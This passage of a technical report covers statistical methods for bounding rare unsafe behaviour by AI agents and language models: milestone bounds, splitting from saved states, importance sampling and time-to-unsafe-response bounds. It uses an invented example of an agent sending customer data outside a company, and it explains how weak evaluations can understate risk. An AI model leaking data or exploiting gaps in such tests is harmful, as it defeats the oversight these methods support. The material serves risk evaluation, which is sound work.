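Here p₁ to p_k are the success probabilities in the tests, and a is the number of segments the checkpoints divide the task into. C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n. With no checkpoints, a is 1 and the first factor is B − k + 1. If the agent keeps all its progress, a is k and the first factor is C(B, k).

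The case without checkpoints shows why this works. To complete four milestones, the agent needs four successes in a row. With ten attempts, that run can end at any attempt from the fourth to the tenth, so there are seven possible positions. For each position, the chance of four successes is at most p₁p₂p₃p₄, so the chance of completing all four milestones is at most seven times that product. The attempts need not be independent, because the third condition limits the chance of each success given everything before it.

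#### A published record reanalysed

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to the "Implement paper" task, on which two Gemini models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. They assumed that those runs were independent and that the three conditions would hold in deployment.

The probability of 40 failures and no successes is at least 2.5% only if the success rates at the four milestones are low enough. Under this constraint, the product of the four rates is largest when they are equal, and each can then be at most 8.8%. The chance of passing all four milestones in a row is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600, with 97.5% confidence. The original bound of 1 in 2,700 is Bayesian, so it has a different meaning and is not directly comparable.

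The next table shows how many attempts the agent could have before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%.

| Failed tests per milestone | Attempts allowed if a failure erases everything | Attempts allowed if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 (the published record) | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

A computer-assisted proof raises the 169 to 185, but the difference between the last two columns matters far more. With 100 attempts, the published record limits the chance of completion to 0.6% if each failure erases all the agent's progress, but is consistent with a 98% chance if the agent keeps its progress.

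The record also doesn't show whether the three conditions hold. Højmark and colleagues found agents reaching the right answer while skipping or reordering milestones, which would violate the first condition. Without the third condition, the record is much less reassuring. If the stages can share any cause, the upper limit that the 40 failures place on the chance of passing all four milestones in a row is about 9%, the same as for 40 failures at the complete task.

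#### How much testing it takes

When the tolerated risk ε is small and α is the accepted chance of a false certificate, the number of failed tests needed is approximately:

ln(1/α) · (B/ε)^(1/k) if a failure erases everything

ln(1/α) · B/(k! · ε)^(1/k) if the agent keeps its progress

For four milestones, a million attempts, a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000 and 97.5% confidence, the first case requires about 1,200 tests and the second about 16 million. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues proved that, for small risks, no valid procedure can work with substantially fewer tests, even if it chooses each test based on earlier results.

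With checkpoints, the best allocation of tests depends on how many attempts the agent has. If it has enough to be almost certain of completing a short segment, testing that segment is wasteful, and the evaluator should divide all tests equally among the milestones of the other segments. Steps that always succeed, such as scripted setup, can also reduce the number of tests needed because they use up attempts. In one example with six steps and 100 attempts, accounting for such steps reduced the number of tests needed from 78 to 63.

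### Restarting from the states that got furthest

Dependence can also make a rare violation easier to measure. If an agent's risk rises after certain early steps, an evaluator can spend most of the testing budget on episodes that have already taken them. Splitting methods do this and then correct for the extra attention:

1. Choose levels that every episode must pass on the way to the violation.
2. Run many episodes from the start and record the share that reaches the first level.
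3. Save the state of each successful episode at the moment it reaches that level.
4. Draw from the saved states at random, with replacement, and run a fresh continuation from each draw.
5. Repeat this at every level, then multiply the shares.

In the following invented example, the violation is sending customer data to an outsider.

| Stage | Runs | Runs that reach the next level | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
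| Start to opening the customer folder | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Opened folder to copying the data into a shared folder | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| Copied data to sending a link outside the company | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The estimated risk is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.04, or 0.02%, which is one episode in 5,000. If that is the true risk, 3,000 complete episodes would contain no leaks 55% of the time. Splitting produced 40 leaks from 3,000 partial runs.

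If the runs in each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 23% of the estimate, and an ordinary test would need about 96,000 episodes to be as precise. But continuations from the same saved state share a history. If all 40 leaks trace back to two of the original episodes, the estimate is much less certain than it would be with independent runs. The evaluator can repeat the whole procedure several times and calculate the standard error from the differences between the results.

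The saved states come from the agent's own episodes, unlike prepared states. For the agent that cooperates in 10% of runs, splitting gives a share of 10% at the first stage and 100% at each later stage, as long as the saved state includes the agent's decision to cooperate. Multiplying these shares gives the correct 10%, whereas tests from prepared states gave 0.01%.

Shared histories also matter when a stage produces no violations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes reach the first level, and ten continuations from each saved state all stay safe. If the 1,000 continuations are treated as independent, and the 10% chance of reaching the first level is taken as exact, the upper bound on the overall risk is about 0.03%. The bound rises to about 0.3% if each saved state counts as only one observation, which is no better than running 1,000 episodes from the start and seeing no violations.

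### Rare events in single responses

Most recent tests of these methods on language models use single responses, not episodes with tools. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many responses to one prompt and pause them at intervals. They use the model's internal activations to judge how likely each partial response is to lead to the rare event, group the responses by that likelihood, and give each group about the same number of continuations. Each partial response has a weight, and a group's total weight stays the same when its members are copied or dropped. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses in which the event occurred.

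This estimate is correct on average however the responses are grouped. Poor grouping only makes it less precise. Each group keeps at least one continuation, so the method can still count a violation that arises by an unexpected route. A simple splitting method would miss that violation if the route bypassed one of the levels.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used splitting to search over prompts and estimate how often a random prompt leads to a response of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 878 tokens each. They varied the prompts behind those responses and kept a new prompt only if its response was also at least that long. They repeated this process twice, with the longest tenth starting at 1,719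 and then 8,118 tokens. In the last set, about a third of the responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 responses. Ordinary sampling with the same number would have found about one response of at least 20,000 tokens.

In four comparisons with ordinary sampling, the average of five runs of this method fell within the 95% interval from the ordinary sample. Those comparisons do not test the method's accuracy for much rarer events. The prompts were artificial strings generated with the help of another model. Using a different model for this changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100, so Eshra and colleagues do not present them as rates for real use.

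Importance sampling makes the event more common, then counts each case for less to correct for this. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, altered a model's weights until it often produced the target event, then multiplied each case by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. For one family of events with probabilities below one in ten million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to alter the model. The experiments used GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma 2 with 2.6 billion parameters.

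The altered model may learn only some of the ways the original could cause the event. Most samples would then miss the others, so the estimate would usually be too low, with no sign of a problem.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) uses another approach, which cuts a response at a random point, generates the rest again, and favours changes that bring the response closer to the rare event. Dorman and colleagues used it to study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known probabilities, it found none of those rarer than about one in 100,000.

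An estimator that returns zero can therefore be as misleading as a test with no violations. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared estimators on very small models and found that the ranking depended on how they weighted underestimates relative to overestimates. Splitting often did best when the two counted equally, but an older method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates counted more, as they might in a safety test.

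### Rare events in multi-step episodes

No published study appears to have used splitting to estimate the risk of complete agentic safety episodes. One difficulty is finding suitable levels, because an agent that deletes a database without any warning signs passes through no intermediate states from which to restart. Yang and colleagues similarly point out that data deletion is easy to recognise when it happens, but there is no natural measure of how close an agent is to doing it.

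Simpler uses of restarts can already narrow estimates of risk. *agent-risk* (2026) assesses how changes to an agent, such as a gate that stops it in certain situations, affect its risk. In one case, it could only place the probability of harm between 2.3% and 42.2% using existing logs alone. After running 485 continuations, it estimated the probability at 2.9% (35 harmful episodes out of 1,200, with a 95% interval of 2.0% to 4.0%). In four comparisons of this kind, the rate of harm in live runs was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than estimated.

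Restarts are fast enough to use in large numbers. In *RippleCP*, restoring a coding agent took 9.7 seconds on average, so the 2,000 restarts in the customer-data example would add about five and a half hours of computing time, which the evaluator can spread over several machines. Checking that each restart is valid may take more work. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how agents recover from errors, compares the restored data with the original before letting the agent act. The simulated user then responds to the new continuation instead of repeating recorded replies. If the software that runs the model rejects the restored history, *SecondChance* reports that case separately. Counting such cases as safe continuations in a safety test would make the agent look less dangerous than it is.

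### Time to the first unsafe response

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many responses a model can give to one prompt before the first unsafe one. This is a survival problem that counts responses instead of steps. The data are also censored, because the evaluator can generate only a limited number of responses per prompt.

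The method first trains a model to predict, from the prompt alone, how many responses it will take to get an unsafe one. It then lowers these predictions until they are too high for about 10% of a separate set of calibration prompts. This gives a lower bound for each new prompt. A bound of 300, for example, means that the first unsafe response should not come before the 300th.

The bounds are guaranteed to hold for about 90% of new prompts, apart from a margin that shrinks as the number of calibration prompts grows. Successive responses to the same prompt can depend on each other in any way, but the prompts must be drawn independently from the same population as future prompts. To apply the method to agents, an evaluator could treat scenarios as prompts and episodes as responses. The independence assumption would then apply to scenarios, as it does for the 7.2% bound.

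The 90% guarantee holds on average over all prompts, but it may not hold for a particular group. The bounds could fail for every medical prompt if those made up a tenth of the total. The guarantee also does not cover prompts that someone selects because their bounds are high. A company would be making this kind of selection if it removed other safeguards for "safe" prompts.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.2 1B with about 30 million responses, and the bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts. An automatic classifier decided which responses were toxic, so the result describes the time to the first response the classifier flags. Their main version caps every bound in advance at a number of responses the sampling budget can support, so a prompt that never produced an unsafe response in testing does not receive an unlimited bound.

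### Longer tasks and repeated use

A test of 25-step episodes with no violations provides no evidence about later steps. An agent could be safe for 25 steps and then commit a violation in every episode, for example because its context fills up and its software removes the safety instructions. Without an assumption about the hazard at later steps, the upper bound on the probability of a violation in a 250-step task is 100%.

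Suppose the hazard after step 25 is never higher than its average over the first 25 steps. A 250-step task then carries at most the risk of ten 25-step stretches in a row. If the 200 clean episodes are independent, the bound rises from 1.5% to 14%. If only the scenarios are independent, it rises from 7.2% to 53%. The true risk may be much lower if a few episodes are risky from the start and the rest are safe throughout, but we cannot tell from a clean record whether they are. If agents become more error-prone as their mistakes accumulate, the assumption fails and even 53% may be too low.

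Repeated use also increases the amount of testing needed. If tasks are independent, showing that 1,000 of them have a combined risk of at most 1% takes about 298,000 clean episodes. Dorman and colleagues describe a method from Jones and colleagues (2025) that reduces the testing by extrapolating from a small set of test prompts to the much larger number a model receives in deployment. The extrapolation works only if the largest risks among the untested prompts follow the pattern found in the tested ones.

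Shared causes change how violations are distributed across tasks. Suppose the risk per task is 1.5% and a company runs 1,000 tasks. The expected number of violations is 15 whether or not the tasks are independent. If they are independent, the company will almost certainly see at least one violation and can respond before many more occur. If a single cause determines the outcome of every task, there is a 98.5% chance of no violations and a 1.5% chance of 1,000.

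Such a cause could be a faulty model update or a hostile message that every copy of the agent reads on the same day. If all 200 test episodes ran on one model version in one afternoon, they provide only one observation of whether the cause was present. With n = 1, the upper bound on the cause's probability is 95%.
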